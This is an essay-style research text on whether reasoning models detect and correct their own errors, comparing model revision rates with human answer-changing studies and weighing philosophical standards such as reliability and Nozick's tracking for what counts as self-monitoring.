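One argument for counting unused information towards a model's sensitivity to error is that it makes better monitoring possible. Training could connect an existing signal to revision, which should be easier than creating a new one. The information is therefore relevant if the question is what a model could learn to do.

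Error information that a probe can decode from a model's activations shouldn't count as sensitivity in the model's revisions. Anyone who can multiply can tell that the line "17 × 4 = 58" is wrong, but the line itself isn't sensitive to the error. Similarly, a sufficiently powerful probe could detect the error from activations that contain 17, 4 and 58 by doing the multiplication itself. Even a simple probe has learned from correctness labels that the model doesn't have.

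Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, makes a similar distinction in philosophy. A system can represent something about the world without being able to correct that representation. What Reynolds calls *corrective control* requires a working route by which a new discrepancy can lead to a repair. If a reasoning model's activations differ after an error but it still writes exactly what it would have written anyway, it has no such route for that error.

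A model with a low hit rate may be missing errors because its internal states don't distinguish them from correct work, in which case more frequent checks of the same kind probably won't help. It may also have information that distinguishes them but not use it when revising. To tell these explanations apart in reasoning models, researchers could compare a probe of the internal states with the model's own revisions on the same traces, using right and wrong attempts at the same problems. They would set the probe to the model's false-alarm rate and count how many more errors it caught. Giving a strong text classifier the same task would show how many of those extra errors a reader could have caught from the trace alone.

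## How often people catch their own mistakes

People also miss many of their own mistakes, so a model's revision rates mean little without human rates for comparison. The closest human parallel to a model's candidate answer is an answer that a student has marked on a multiple-choice exam but can still change. Psychologists have counted such changes since the 1920s, mostly to find out whether students should trust their first instinct.

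When students change an exam answer, they correct a mistake more often than they introduce one. Wirtz, Kruger and colleagues had coders look for changed answers in the midterm exams of 1,561 psychology students at the University of Illinois. The coders found 3,291 changes, about two per student, of which 51 percent went from wrong to right, 25 percent from right to wrong, and 23 percent from one wrong answer to another. None of the 33 studies in a 1984 review by Benjamin, Cavell and Shallenberger found that students did worse by changing answers. In a later meta-analysis of 75 studies, cited by Procop, McCarthy and colleagues (2025) in *Pathology program directors beliefs on changing answers and literature review*, 57 percent of changes went from wrong to right and 21 percent from right to wrong.

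*Counterfactual thinking and the first instinct fallacy* (2005), by Kruger, Wirtz and Miller, argues that the mistaken belief in sticking with a first answer comes partly from regret. People regret switching away from a right answer more than failing to switch from a wrong one. In one of their experiments, people remembered switching as less successful than it had been, so we can't rely on people's own accounts of how often they correct themselves.

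### From shares of changes to rates

These percentages are shares of *changes*. To compare people with models, we need the wrong-to-right and right-to-wrong rates. The two kinds of figure are related by

wrong-to-right rate ÷ right-to-wrong rate = (number fixed ÷ number spoiled) × a ÷ (1 − a)

where a is the initial accuracy. Suppose a group fixes two answers for every one it spoils. If it starts at 80 percent accuracy, its wrong-to-right rate is eight times its right-to-wrong rate. If it starts at 33 percent, the two rates are about equal, as they were for the small Qwen model that d'Aliberti and Ribeiro forced to reconsider.

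Two studies report enough data to estimate how often people catch their own mistakes. *Answer changing in multiple choice assessment change that answer when in doubt* (Bauer, Kopp and Fischer, 2007) analyzes a 78-question exam taken by 79 medical students in Munich, who marked every change on their question sheets. *Beyond the Bubble* (Hardy, Kostal and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which students read a geology text and answered questions on it. In the first, 105 students answered eight questions, spent five minutes listing countries, and then saw each question again with their own answer. In the second, 298 students answered 16 questions while a program recorded every change of selection, even those made moments after the first click.

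| | Medical exam | Geology, second look | Geology, every click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers fixed | 8% | 8% | 24% |
| Wrong answers changed to other wrong answers | 4% | 5% | 9% |
| Right answers spoiled | 1.6% | 1.4% | 7% |
| d′ | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| c | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.0 |

(These are estimates from the published scores and counts. The last two rows treat every changed answer as one that the student flagged as wrong. In the last column, "wrong" and "right" describe the selection just before the final one.)

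When students reviewed their answers, they corrected about one wrong answer in twelve and changed fewer than one right answer in sixty to a wrong one. Recording every click tripled the share of wrong answers corrected, but it raised the share of right answers spoiled by an even larger factor. Students in the two geology experiments were about equally good at telling wrong answers from right ones (sensitivity) and differed mainly in how readily they changed an answer (criterion). The experiments used different students and procedures, so the similar sensitivity could be partly luck.

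When GPT-3.5 reviewed its CommonSenseQA answers with the neutral prompt, it changed about 10 percent of its wrong answers and 1 percent of its right ones. The students' results were much like this, although their questions were quite different.

Advice can make students change more answers, much as a prompt can with a model. Bauer and colleagues told 41 of their students that changing an answer when in doubt usually helps. Those students changed an average of 4.8 answers, compared with 3.3 in the other group. They also gained more points from their changes (1.8 compared with 0.9), but this difference wasn't statistically significant.

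Like many of the machine studies, neither human study has a fresh-attempt baseline. Students change their answers to difficult questions more often, as Procop and colleagues note, and those are also the questions they tend to get wrong. A d′ of about 1 therefore probably overstates how well students can tell a right answer from a wrong one on the same question.

### Second looks that change nothing

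Computer-based exams can also record when someone goes back to a question and leaves the answer unchanged. Ouyang, Harik and colleagues examined the logs of 27,830 candidates for a US medical license in *Investigation of answer changes on the USMLE® Step 2 Clinical Knowledge examination*. In an hour-long block of 40 to 45 questions, the average candidate went back to 16 and kept the same answer on 14.6 of them, or 91 percent. Candidates changed a wrong answer to a right one on about 4 percent of return visits.

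That is close to the share of confirmatory checks that Kang and colleagues found in reasoning traces, so checks that nearly always confirm an answer are not unique to models. The comparison is loose, though, because the logs don't record whether a return visit was a careful rereading or a click on the way to another question.

Stronger candidates went back to more questions than those who failed the exam (17.9 versus 12.1). They also corrected 1.58 answers for each one they changed from right to wrong, compared with 1.28 for those who failed. These ratios understate how much better the stronger candidates were at choosing which answers to change, because those candidates had fewer wrong answers to fix.

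If a student marks B on a paper exam and leaves it, the answer sheet looks the same whether the student reread the question or never returned to it. *Partial Identification of Answer Reviewing Effects in Multiple-Choice Exams* (Kim, 2019) works out how much this matters. The sheets show the results of some reviews, but not how the unreviewed answers would have fared if reviewed.

Suppose 100 students answer one question (the numbers are invented). Sixty are right and keep their answer, and 30 are wrong and keep theirs. Six change from wrong to right, two from right to wrong, and two from one wrong answer to another. Now compare a world in which everyone reviews the answer with one in which nobody does. At worst, all 60 unchanged right answers belong to students who didn't review but would have spoiled them. At best, all 30 unchanged wrong answers belong to students who would have fixed them.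 The effect of review on accuracy is then anywhere between

6 − 2 − 60 = −56 points

and

6 − 2 + 30 = +34 points.

Kim narrows this range by assuming that, if the students who didn't review had done so, more would have corrected a wrong answer than changed a right one to a wrong one. That seems reasonable, but we can't test it using answer sheets. Without the assumption, we can conclude from the surplus of good changes only that reviewing helped the students who chose to do it.

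Experimenters can avoid some of this by deciding who gets to review. When Vispoel did so in *Reviewing and Changing Answers on Computerized Fixed-Item Vocabulary Tests*, the people allowed to review changed 3.63 percent of their answers. They corrected 2.25 answers for each one they changed from right to wrong, and the test took 35 percent longer.

Hardy and colleagues had students review every answer. Half of the students only had to keep or change each answer and rate their confidence. They spent an average of 5.8 seconds per question, compared with 17 the first time, so they probably only glanced at many of their answers. The other half had to explain every answer in writing. They took 37 seconds per question but revised no more often, and the experiment found no sign that they became more accurate.

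### What prompts people to change an answer

Students seem to decide which answers to change largely by how confident they feel. In the first geology experiment, when a student's confidence in an answer was one point above their average on a five-point scale, the odds that they changed it were 45 percent lower. The odds that the answer was right were about twice as high, so confidence was a useful but far from perfect guide.

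Results from real exams are similar. In *The instinct fallacy*, Feather, Zmuda and colleagues (2015) had undergraduates track their performance on each question during a real exam and note any revisions. According to The Conversation's *Should you rely on first instincts when answering a multiple choice exam*, both revising an answer and keeping the original could lead to more right answers than wrong ones. Only the confidence that students recorded at the time predicted which would work better.

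The hypothesis that backtracking reflects uncertainty therefore has a human counterpart. People's behavior is a useful comparison for models, but errors aren't the only reason people revise their answers.

The time people take to change an answer is only a weak sign of whether the change is correct. In an anatomy course described by Procop and colleagues, a single change from wrong to right took 45 seconds on average, while changes that ended in a wrong answer took about two minutes. The difference seems to be that people noticed a mistake in the first case and struggled with the question in the second. But in the much larger licensing exam, the gap nearly disappeared after adjusting for the candidate's ability and the question's difficulty. Changes from wrong to right took 44 seconds, and changes from right to wrong took 46.

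### Slips and mistaken beliefs

People catch a much larger share of their errors in some kinds of work. Allwood and Montgomery (1982), in *Detection of errors in statistical problem solving*, had ten people think aloud while solving two statistics problems, and told another ten to check each step after finishing it. The participants detected 25 of 56 errors (45 percent) while working. Telling people to check their steps eliminated nine errors.

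Allwood and Montgomery's figure is far above the 8 percent of wrong answers that students fixed on a second look, but it covers errors in the working. An exam study counts only answers that were still wrong when the student marked them, after the student had a chance to catch errors in the working.

Whether people catch an error also depends on what kind it is. A *slip* is a failure to carry out something the person knows how to do, like the 58 in the pencil problem. With a *mistaken belief*, the person correctly carries out a wrong plan, like the six starting positions that led to 4,320 in the bookshelf problem. Both people and models usually find a slip when they redo the work, but they usually repeat an error that comes from a mistaken belief.

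About half of the errors that Allwood and Montgomery's participants detected were computational. The most common clue was an extreme result. This clue is useful for catching a misplaced decimal point, which might turn an average height of 1.7 meters into 17, but it is a poor guide to a wrong choice of formula, because the result can look ordinary.

Suppose that a person catches 70 percent of slips and 10 percent of mistaken beliefs (these rates are invented):

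| | Errors that are slips | Errors that are mistaken beliefs | Share of all errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long arithmetic | 80% | 20% | 58% |
| Unfamiliar geology | 20% | 80% | 22% |

The person catches each kind of error at the same rate in both rows. The overall rate falls by more than half because the mix of errors is different, so there is no single human detection rate to use as a standard for models.

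Many wrong answers in an exam are probably closer to mistaken beliefs than to slips. Rereading the question won't help a student who doesn't know how a mineral differs from a rock, and confidence won't help much either if the student feels sure of the wrong answer. Results from the Munich exam are consistent with this. When students changed an answer a second time or more, 78 percent of the changes went from one wrong answer to another, and Bauer and colleagues conclude that the students were mostly guessing by then.

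On some questions, people's changes can even do more harm than good. Kim analyzed a 53-question state mathematics test taken by 71,902 fourth graders. On 52 of the questions, more children changed from wrong to right than from right to wrong. On the other question, 595 children changed from wrong to right and 1,238 from right to wrong. The cause is unknown because the question's wording isn't available. A wrong option that became more tempting on a second reading would produce this result, even among children who revised sensibly on the other questions.

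### People and models on the same questions

The studies so far compare people on one set of questions with models on another. In *Reflection or Re-Generation*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) gave people and models the same questions and instructions. For each question, the person or model answered once, then saw an earlier answer and agreed or disagreed with it.

Each of the three tasks had 10 to 15 crowdworkers, all based in India and with at least a high-school education. Each of the 709 questions in the mathematics task gave an answer that might be wrong and asked which of four explanations best matched it. The second task asked workers to rate 908 movie reviews from 1 to 10, and the third had 250 questions about the order of events.

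| | Mathematics, first → second | Order of events, first → second | Rating error, first → second |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, average | 83.0% → 88.0% | 38.2% → 40.0% | 2.43 → 2.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.9% → 81.5% | 53.6% → 54.8% | 1.59 → 2.06 |
| GPT-4o | 80.1% → 78.7% | 52.8% → 52.8% | 1.76 → 2.02 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% → 95.3% | 53.6% → 52.0% | 1.79 → 1.94 |

(The rating error is the average squared distance from the true rating, so lower is better.)

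People improved on all three tasks, and none of the models did. On ratings and the order of events, people started out worse, so they had more room to improve. The fairest comparison is between people and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in mathematics, where they started level. People gained five points and Claude lost 1.4. People started at 83 percent, so they must have fixed at least 29 percent of their wrong answers to gain five points, several times the share in the exam studies.

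Tao and colleagues conclude that when a model reviews its answer, it is really producing a new answer influenced by the old one. They say this happens because a model can't reduce its uncertainty about the right answer without outside information. But the lack of outside information can't explain the difference between people and models, because the procedure gave people none either. Thinking again about the same information can help anyone who missed something in it the first time.

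The paper's evidence on fresh attempts is better. Each model also answered every question ten more times without seeing its first answer. In mathematics, none of the five models tested did significantly better by reviewing than by starting afresh. The paper reports the same for the other tasks, but its own table shows that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 54.8 percent on the order of events after review and 53.0 percent afresh, a statistically significant gain.

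There was no such control for the people, so their improvement may have several other explanations. Each worker answered roughly 200 to 300 of the mathematics questions in the first round, so some of the improvement could come from practice at an unusual task. Some second-round answers were reviews of another worker's answer. It isn't clear whether the averages include these, but if they do, those answers had the benefit of two independent opinions.

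The instructions add another difficulty because the published prompt describes the earlier answer as "another annotator's", which would make even a review of one's own work look like a review of someone else's. The prompt also invites disagreement. When Tao and colleagues told models to change a movie rating only if they found a specific error, the models made far fewer changes and the reviews did less harm.

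The comparison also omits how often people changed wrong answers and how often they changed right ones, which are the figures we most want. Tao and colleagues do report, however, that in mathematics the models changed wrong answers 3 to 21 times as often as right ones. The models' failure to improve therefore doesn't mean they couldn't tell wrong answers from right ones. Hard questions will again account for some of that difference.

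Another test suggests that part of the problem was finding a better answer. When told that an answer was wrong, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed it 37 percent of the time and Llama-3.1-405B only 17 percent. Picking at random from the other three options would have fixed 33 percent. People didn't take this test, so we don't know whether they would have done better. Two newer models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2, also lost a little accuracy when reviewing mathematics answers (0.4 and 1.1 points).

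### Using human figures as a baseline

A fairer comparison of people and models would add a fresh-attempt group for people, use neutral instructions, and report rates separately for initially wrong and initially right answers. It would also start counting at the same point for people and models. Exam studies miss errors that students correct before marking an answer, just as counts that start from a model's first candidate answer miss its earlier repairs. Ouyang and colleagues also exclude changes made before the test-taker moves to another question, while the second geology experiment includes them.

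A reasoning trace includes some of the work that people would do in their heads. If researchers count every correction in the trace but only the changes people mark on an exam, the model will seem to correct itself much more often than people do. The best solution would be to have people write out their working too, much as Allwood and Montgomery's participants spoke theirs aloud, although this might change how carefully they check.

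The kinds of error need to match as well. Suppose that 90 percent of the people who answer 4,320 to the bookshelf problem confirm that answer when they check it, and that a model does too. This isn't evidence either way about whether the model is sensitive to error, because people who catch most of their slips would confirm the answer, and so would a model that confirmed everything. To find out, we would have to look at how often the model catches its own slips on similar problems and how often it questions correct work.

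A human baseline is more informative for mistakes that people usually catch. If most people who make a particular mistake notice it when they reread their working, then rereading can expose it. If a model makes the same mistake and repeatedly confirms it with equivalent working in front of it, the difficulty of noticing the error doesn't explain its failure.

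## How much sensitivity to error would count as monitoring

To monitor its work, a model has to track its errors and act on what it finds, but this definition leaves open how good the tracking has to be. There are at least six possible standards:

- The model flags wrong work more often than right work.
- It does so by more than fresh attempts at the same questions would explain.
- Its revisions raise accuracy overall.
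- It misses few errors and raises few false alarms.
- It catches its errors about as well as people do on similar tasks.
- Its flags depend on the errors themselves, so that a flag would have been absent if the step had been right.

Philosophers have long debated similar standards for when a belief tracks a fact, and psychologists have long debated how to measure people's knowledge of their own performance.

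### Better than chance

The only natural threshold for monitoring is any sensitivity to error above zero. If a model flags right and wrong work equally often, its flags carry no information about errors. Any difference carries some information, and Yu and colleagues proved that even a small difference can raise accuracy when retries carry no penalty. Psychologists use about the same threshold for people. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, count people as above chance if they are confident in their right answers more often than in their wrong ones.

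But a model could meet this standard with very little sensitivity to its errors. If it flags 11 percent of its errors and 10 percent of its correct work, its d′ is only about 0.05, yet with enough traces researchers could still show that it is above chance.

A detector of hard questions is a more serious counterexample because it can score well. Take the earlier example of 100 easy and 100 hard questions, which a model solves 90 and 30 percent of the time, and suppose it flags its answer to every hard question:

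| | Flagged | Total | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 70 | 80 | 87.5% |
| Right answers | 30 | 120 | 25% |

The model's d′ is about 1.8, higher than the 1.67 for Gemma 3 27B in Kumaran and colleagues' trivia experiment. Yet the model could have placed every flag before it wrote any answers, because the flags reflect useful information about the questions but none about its work on them.

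Fleming and Lau avoid this problem by assuming that difficulty stays roughly constant, so that changes in accuracy and confidence from one question to the next come from the person rather than the questions.

Fleming and Lau also warn that d′ assumes the internal signals for right and wrong answers follow normal curves with the same spread. That is often reasonable when people judge something outside themselves, such as whether a light flashed. The assumption fails when they judge their own answers, so d′ can change even if only their willingness to express confidence has changed. Comparing the d′ of a model that flags readily with that of a model that rarely flags anything is therefore risky. Fleming and Lau recommend measures that use graded confidence ratings, which a "wait" can't provide because it is either present or absent.

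### Better than a fresh attempt

The detector of hard questions flags every answer to a hard question and no answers to an easy one, so it scores zero for sensitivity to error when researchers compare right and wrong answers to the same question. A model that flags more wrong answers than right ones in this comparison must be responding to something about the answer or the working that led to it.

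A model's flags can depend on something other than whether its answers are wrong. Suppose a model answers each of ten questions 100 times and flags any answer that differs from its usual one for that question. The usual answer appears 80 times on every question. It is right on nine questions and wrong on the tenth, where the other 20 answers are right.

| | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged |
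|---|---|---|
| Nine questions | 180 of 180 | 0 of 720 |
| Tenth question | 0 of 80 | 20 of 20 |
| All ten | 180 of 260 (69%) | 20 of 740 (3%) |

This model flags any answer that differs from the one it usually gives. It easily beats the fresh-attempt baseline, and replacing every flagged answer with its usual one would raise its accuracy from 74 to 90 percent. But on the tenth question, where its usual answer is wrong, it approves every mistake and flags every correct answer.

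We could say that the model monitors its own consistency, which is a real and often useful ability. But it differs from noticing mistakes, because monitoring consistency doesn't catch errors that the model makes consistently.

The baseline can also be too strict. If a model never solves a question, however many times it tries, there are no right answers to compare with its wrong ones, so the question drops out of the analysis. Suppose that on such a question the model concludes that a school has −39 pencils left, writes that this is impossible, and then fails to find the right number. The analysis would leave this case out, even though the model caught its own error.

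### Better results overall

Many readers will care most about whether revisions make a model more accurate, and if they do, asking how may seem pedantic. Judging revisions by whether they improve accuracy also covers the second half of the definition, since a model that notices its errors and carries on regardless isn't using what it noticed.

Accuracy can rise without any monitoring. Suppose a model has an 80 percent chance of solving each problem in a set. If it works out every problem three times independently and keeps the majority answer, it will get at least two of the three right 89.6 percent of the time. The model follows the same procedure whether or not its first attempt was wrong.

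A model that rechecks everything may still be monitoring its work. If we count each recheck as a flag, the model flags 100 percent of its errors and 100 percent of its correct work, so by that measure it has no sensitivity to error. But suppose an accountant adds up every column twice. She does the second addition whether or not she has made an error, so her monitoring lies in what she does when the totals differ, which is to stop, find the slip and correct it. Similarly, if a model writes "wait, let me check" after every answer, we have to look at what the checks conclude to find out whether it is monitoring its work.

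Accuracy can also fall when a model detects errors well but starts with few to repair. Gemma flagged 32 percent of its wrong answers and 2 percent of its right ones. If a model with those rates repaired half of the wrong answers it flagged and spoiled half of the right answers it flagged, it would gain 3.2 points starting from 75.5 percent accuracy and lose 0.7 points starting from 98 percent.

A defender of this standard could reply that the purpose of revision is to improve the answer, even if it sometimes fails. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) argues that what a thing is for depends on its history. Roughly, a heart's function is to pump blood because earlier hearts pumped blood, and this helps explain why the heart exists. A diseased heart that can't pump still has that function. Some things may even fail to perform their function most of the time. For example, a typical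 mating display might not attract a mate.

This fits reward training quite well. If a model rechecks its work because earlier rechecks repaired errors and so earned rewards, then repairing errors is the function of its rechecks, even if few of them succeed. Researchers would need evidence from earlier stages of training to establish this, and the history may turn out differently. In OLMo-3, the word "wait" became common during a stage of training on data that included reasoning traces, so the model may have learned it mainly by imitation. (Words can also have functions in Millikan's theory, and a copied "wait" might inherit one from the text it came from.)

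A mechanism can have a function without performing it, though. Millikan mentions a train brake made by A. A. Milne's Christopher Robin: "It's a very good brake, but it hasn't worked yet." A mechanism whose function is to catch errors might never have caught one since training ended. We could still call it a monitor, as we call a broken can opener a can opener, but we couldn't say the model is monitoring its work.

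Millikan's theory is also a poor test of monitoring because it makes function depend on history. If a perfect copy of a person came together by chance, its heart would have no function under the theory. Likewise, a chance copy of a model would not have the function of flagging errors, even though it would flag exactly the same errors as the original. Anyone deciding whether to trust those flags should treat the two models alike.

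### Few misses and few false alarms

In ordinary speech, a good monitor is a reliable one. The philosopher Alvin Goldman made reliability central to the theory of justified belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) describes his view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that produces a high share of true beliefs. Goldman leaves the exact share vague, but it presumably has to be well above half, though it doesn't have to be 100 percent.

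To apply this to a model, we can treat a flag as the belief that an answer is wrong. The results for a detector with Gemma's rates depend heavily on how often the model makes errors. These are the figures for 1,000 answers:

| Initial accuracy | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Share of flags that fall on errors | Share of unflagged answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 160 | 10 | 94% | 59% |
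| 75.5% | 78 | 15 | 84% | 82% |
| 90% | 32 | 18 | 64% | 93% |
| 98% | 6 | 20 | 25% | 99% |

At 75.5 percent accuracy, which is Gemma's own level, about 84 percent of the detector's flags are correct. At 98 percent accuracy, only about a quarter are correct, because there are so few errors left to flag. The detector misses 68 percent of the errors in every row.

If we apply Goldman's measure to every verdict, including the implied verdict that an unflagged answer is right, a model that never flags anything can count as more reliable than this detector. When 98 percent of answers are right, the detector's verdicts are correct 97 percent of the time, while a model that flags nothing is correct 98 percent of the time. Flagging nothing scores higher whenever more than about 94 percent of answers are right.

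"Reliable" can therefore refer to any of these:

- the share of errors that the model flags
- the share of correct work that it leaves alone
- the share of its flags that fall on errors
- the share of its unflagged work that is right
- the share of all its verdicts that are correct

Only the first two don't depend on how common errors are, and even they depend on which errors the model makes. When Kumaran and colleagues had Gemma judge wrong answers it hadn't produced, its d′ was 2.57 for the most plausible ones and 5.08 for answers unrelated to the question, compared with 1.67 for its own answers. A model that is 98 percent accurate has probably eliminated its obvious errors, so its hit rate would probably be lower than the table assumes.

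A smoke alarm shows why we shouldn't insist that most flags be correct. Suppose there is a fire on one evening in 10,000. The alarm sounds in 99 percent of fires, but burnt toast also sets it off on 1 percent of ordinary evenings. It gives about 100 false alarms for every fire, so about 99 percent of its alarms are false. This is because fires are rare. The alarm is still an excellent fire detector, with a d′ of about 4.65, and checking the kitchen takes only a minute.

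We also shouldn't require that a model miss few of its errors. A spelling checker that flags only words typed twice in a row monitors well for doubled words, even though it misses nearly every other kind of typing error. Similarly, a model might reliably catch its arithmetic slips but never catch a false assumption, like the six starting positions in the bookshelf problem.

Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, requires more than high reliability. He holds that a signal carries the information that something is so only if the probability that it is so, given the signal, is 1. A gas gauge, for example, carries the information that there is gas in the tank only if its reading guarantees that there is some. By this standard, none of Gemma's flags carries the information that an answer is wrong.

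One of Dretske's reasons for requiring certainty is that copying a signal should preserve its information. If one signal guarantees a second, and the second guarantees a fact, then the first guarantees the fact. The same does not hold for probabilities below 1. Suppose 84 percent of a model's flags fall on errors, and 90 percent of the flags a model judge reports are real. Then only about 77 percent of the reported flags fall on errors, if the judge's mistakes are typical unflagged answers. Any study that uses a judge to detect flags loses some information in this way.

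Dretske's requirement is too strict for monitoring, because a single false alarm would disqualify a person or a smoke alarm. Dretske does assume suitable background conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives his example of a doorbell, which would stop indicating a visitor if squirrels began to ring doorbells. Millikan's approach is less strict. When a beaver slaps its tail on the water to warn of danger, other beavers dive. The splash can mean danger even if there often isn't any, provided that danger was present often enough in the past for diving to benefit the beavers.

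Every version of this standard is hard to apply to a solver that makes almost no errors. If it makes none in a test, its hit rate is zero divided by zero. If it makes 20 in 1,000 answers and flags six of them, its measured hit rate is 30 percent, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 15 to 52 percent. The solver's answers may contain few errors because it repaired the others before answering, or it may have made no others and, like a pocket calculator, have no way to catch one.

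Goldman's theory offers a way to handle this case, because reliability can refer to what actually happens or to what would happen in other possible situations. In the second sense, we can ask how the solver would respond if it made a mistake, and planting errors is an imperfect way to find out.

Frequent flagging can also be mistaken for reliable detection. Dong and colleagues changed how readily models decided to use a tool by altering their internal activations. On one benchmark, this raised a Mistral model's rate of tool calls from 37 to 55 percent, and its accuracy fell by about three points. They also trained the change into other models without significantly affecting their sensitivity. Accuracy rose in models that had been too reluctant to act and fell in those that had been too ready. Training could presumably make a reasoning model write "wait, that's wrong" more often in the same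 way, which would raise its hit rate without making it better at recognizing errors.

### As good as people

People are the clearest example we have of a system that monitors its own work, so any standard that excludes them is too strict. Human rates of error detection and false alarms also give us a specific target. If a model matches a careful student on both, it would seem unfair to say that only the student is monitoring.

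A system can be less sensitive to its errors than people are to theirs, though, and still count as monitoring them. According to Fleming and Lau, several studies have found that some nonhuman animals can tell their correct judgments from their incorrect ones. It was unknown in 2014 whether macaque monkeys do this as efficiently as people. If they turned out to be half as good at it, we would still conclude that they monitor their judgments, but less well than we do.

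Matching human sensitivity isn't sufficient either, because the detector of hard questions has a d′ of 1.8, compared with about 1 for the students in the exam studies. Part of the students' score may also come from the difficulty of the questions. And people monitor badly on some tasks. On the question where twice as many fourth graders changed a right answer to a wrong one as did the reverse, matching the children would not be evidence that a model monitors its errors.

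Comparisons are also unfair unless the model and the people do about equally well on the task, because the same person will seem better at judging their own answers on an easy task than on a hard one. In Fleming and Lau's extreme case, someone guesses on every trial, so the right answers are correct only by luck and no insight could separate them from the wrong ones.

Fleming and Lau recommend a measure that corrects for this. Researchers calculate the d′ that an ideal judge would need to produce a person's confidence ratings, called *meta-d′*. Dividing this by the person's actual d′ on the task gives their *metacognitive efficiency*. An efficiency of 0.7 means that 30 percent of the evidence available for the decision is lost when the person judges how well they did.

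The same correction matters for Kruger and Dunning's finding that the worst performers misjudge their ability the most. Fleming and Lau point out that we would expect people with less evidence to make noisier self-judgments, even if their efficiency is normal. For the same reason, a model that is better than people at mathematics could look like a better monitor without being more efficient.

Meta-d′ needs a task with its own d′, such as choosing between two options, but a free-form answer to a mathematics problem doesn't provide one. For reasoning traces, the best substitute is to match people and models on accuracy, questions and kinds of error.

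### Dependent on the error itself

The detector of hard questions, the vote among attempts and the habit of rechecking everything can all flag an error, but they would often have done the same thing if the step had been right. This suggests that the standard for monitoring should be whether the response depends on the step being wrong.

Philosophers know this idea as *sensitivity*, which here means something different from d′. Becker and Black, in *The resilience of sensitivity*, trace it to work by Dretske and Goldman in the 1970s, but it is most closely associated with Robert Nozick. In Nozick's *Knowledge and Scepticism* (1988), a person knows something only if their belief is true and meets two further conditions:

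- If it weren't true, the person wouldn't believe it.
- If it were true, the person would believe it.

A belief that meets both conditions *tracks* the truth. They concern situations close to the actual one, not every situation we could imagine.

Here the fact is "this step is wrong", and the flag stands in for the belief. In the pencil problem, a model writes 17 × 4 = 58 and then "Wait, that's wrong". The first condition concerns false alarms, and it holds if the model wouldn't have flagged the correct answer, 68. The second concerns misses, and it holds if the model would still have flagged the mistake had the trace differed slightly, for example in the wording before the multiplication.

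The second condition matters because a model could meet the first by luck. If a model flags one error in a thousand and never flags correct work, it would not have raised any of its flags had the step been right. But it would usually have missed the same mistake. Nozick makes the same point when he writes that his first condition "tells us only half the story".

Reasoning models choose their tokens partly at random, so we have to ask how likely a model was to write "wait" without the error, rather than whether it would have. In Kou and colleagues' experiment, OLMo-3 wrote "wait" about a third as often after correct steps as after the matching planted errors. If an error never prevents a "wait" that would otherwise have appeared, then about a third of those written after an error would have appeared anyway, and the other two thirds depended on the error.

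We can't do this calculation with Gemma's rates of 32 and 2 percent because they come from different questions. How the model treats a right answer to one question doesn't tell us how it would have treated a right answer to another. Dong and colleagues' tests are a good example to follow because they present the same tool in two situations, such as a humidifier in a very dry room and in a dangerously wet one. The model needs the same knowledge in both cases, and only the fact that decides the answer changes.

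Changing one fact usually changes others. A planted error, for example, is usually unlikely text as well as a mistake. In Dretske's example, all the spheres in some area happen to be plastic, and a signal can depend on a thing being a sphere without depending on its being plastic. Similarly, a model's flags can depend on how unlikely the text is rather than on whether it is wrong, even if unlikely text and errors nearly always occur together in a test.

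A revision's dependence on the error can also come from outside the model. In the 2023 experiments that used the answer key, a program asked the model for a revision only when its answer was wrong. Those revisions met both of Nozick's conditions very well, but the program did the monitoring. To count as monitoring by the model, the dependence has to come through the model's own processing.

The standard can also exclude real detection. Suppose a model always rechecks its work at the end. In one trace it notices the 58 halfway through, writes "wait" and fixes it. If the step had been right, it would still have written "wait" later, during the final recheck. Nozick discusses cases like this, in which a backup cause would have produced the same effect. We can handle this one by defining the flag more specifically, as the statement that 17 × 4 isn't 58. The model wouldn't have written that if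 the step had been right.

Tracking also has problems as a theory of knowledge. Barrington's *Where Tracking Loses Traction* gives thirteen counterexamples to Nozick's version. These matter less here, because a model can monitor its work without knowing, in the philosopher's sense, that a step is wrong.

### Degree or threshold

Almost everything in these standards is a matter of degree. Hit rates and false-alarm rates can take any value, and a model can be good at catching one kind of error and bad at another. Justification also comes in degrees in Goldman's theory, where more reliable processes produce more justified beliefs. It may therefore be a mistake to look for a threshold for monitoring, and we could instead report how well each model does.

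Any threshold also risks being arbitrary. Dretske gives this as a reason for demanding certainty. If we draw a ball without looking from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, we don't know that it is red, and we still wouldn't know with any larger number of red balls short of 100. Millikan raises a similar objection to theories that define purposeful behavior by how strongly it correlates with reaching a goal, because any choice of how strong the correlation must be would be arbitrary.

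The reply is that we still need to be able to say whether or not a model monitors its reasoning. People often use the "aha moment" to argue that reasoning models do, and we can't assess that conclusion if every model with a d′ above zero counts as monitoring to some degree. A vague threshold would be good enough. Some people are clearly tall and others clearly aren't, even though no exact height makes someone tall. Millikan also accepts borderline cases between clear examples, and objects only when the whole distinction is arbitrary.

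One way to satisfy both sides is to use a threshold for the kind of dependence and degrees for everything else. A model would count as monitoring a given kind of error if most of its flags on those errors would have been absent had the step been right. In terms of rates for matched right and wrong steps, its false-alarm rate has to be less than half its hit rate. This gives plausible results in the clear cases:

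| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Flags that depend on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barely above chance | 11% | 10% | 9% |
| Detector of hard questions, on one hard question | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| OLMo-3's "wait", planted errors | 73.7% | 25.4% | 66% |

(The last column is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, divided by the hit rate. The OLMo-3 figure might reflect unlikely text rather than error.)

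The cutoff of one half is a convention, but it has a clear meaning and doesn't shift with how common errors are. It would be a mistake to also require a model to flag more than half of its errors. Gemma would fail with 32 percent, and so would the students in the Munich exam, who changed only about 12 percent of their wrong answers. It makes more sense to say that they monitor their answers but miss most of their mistakes.

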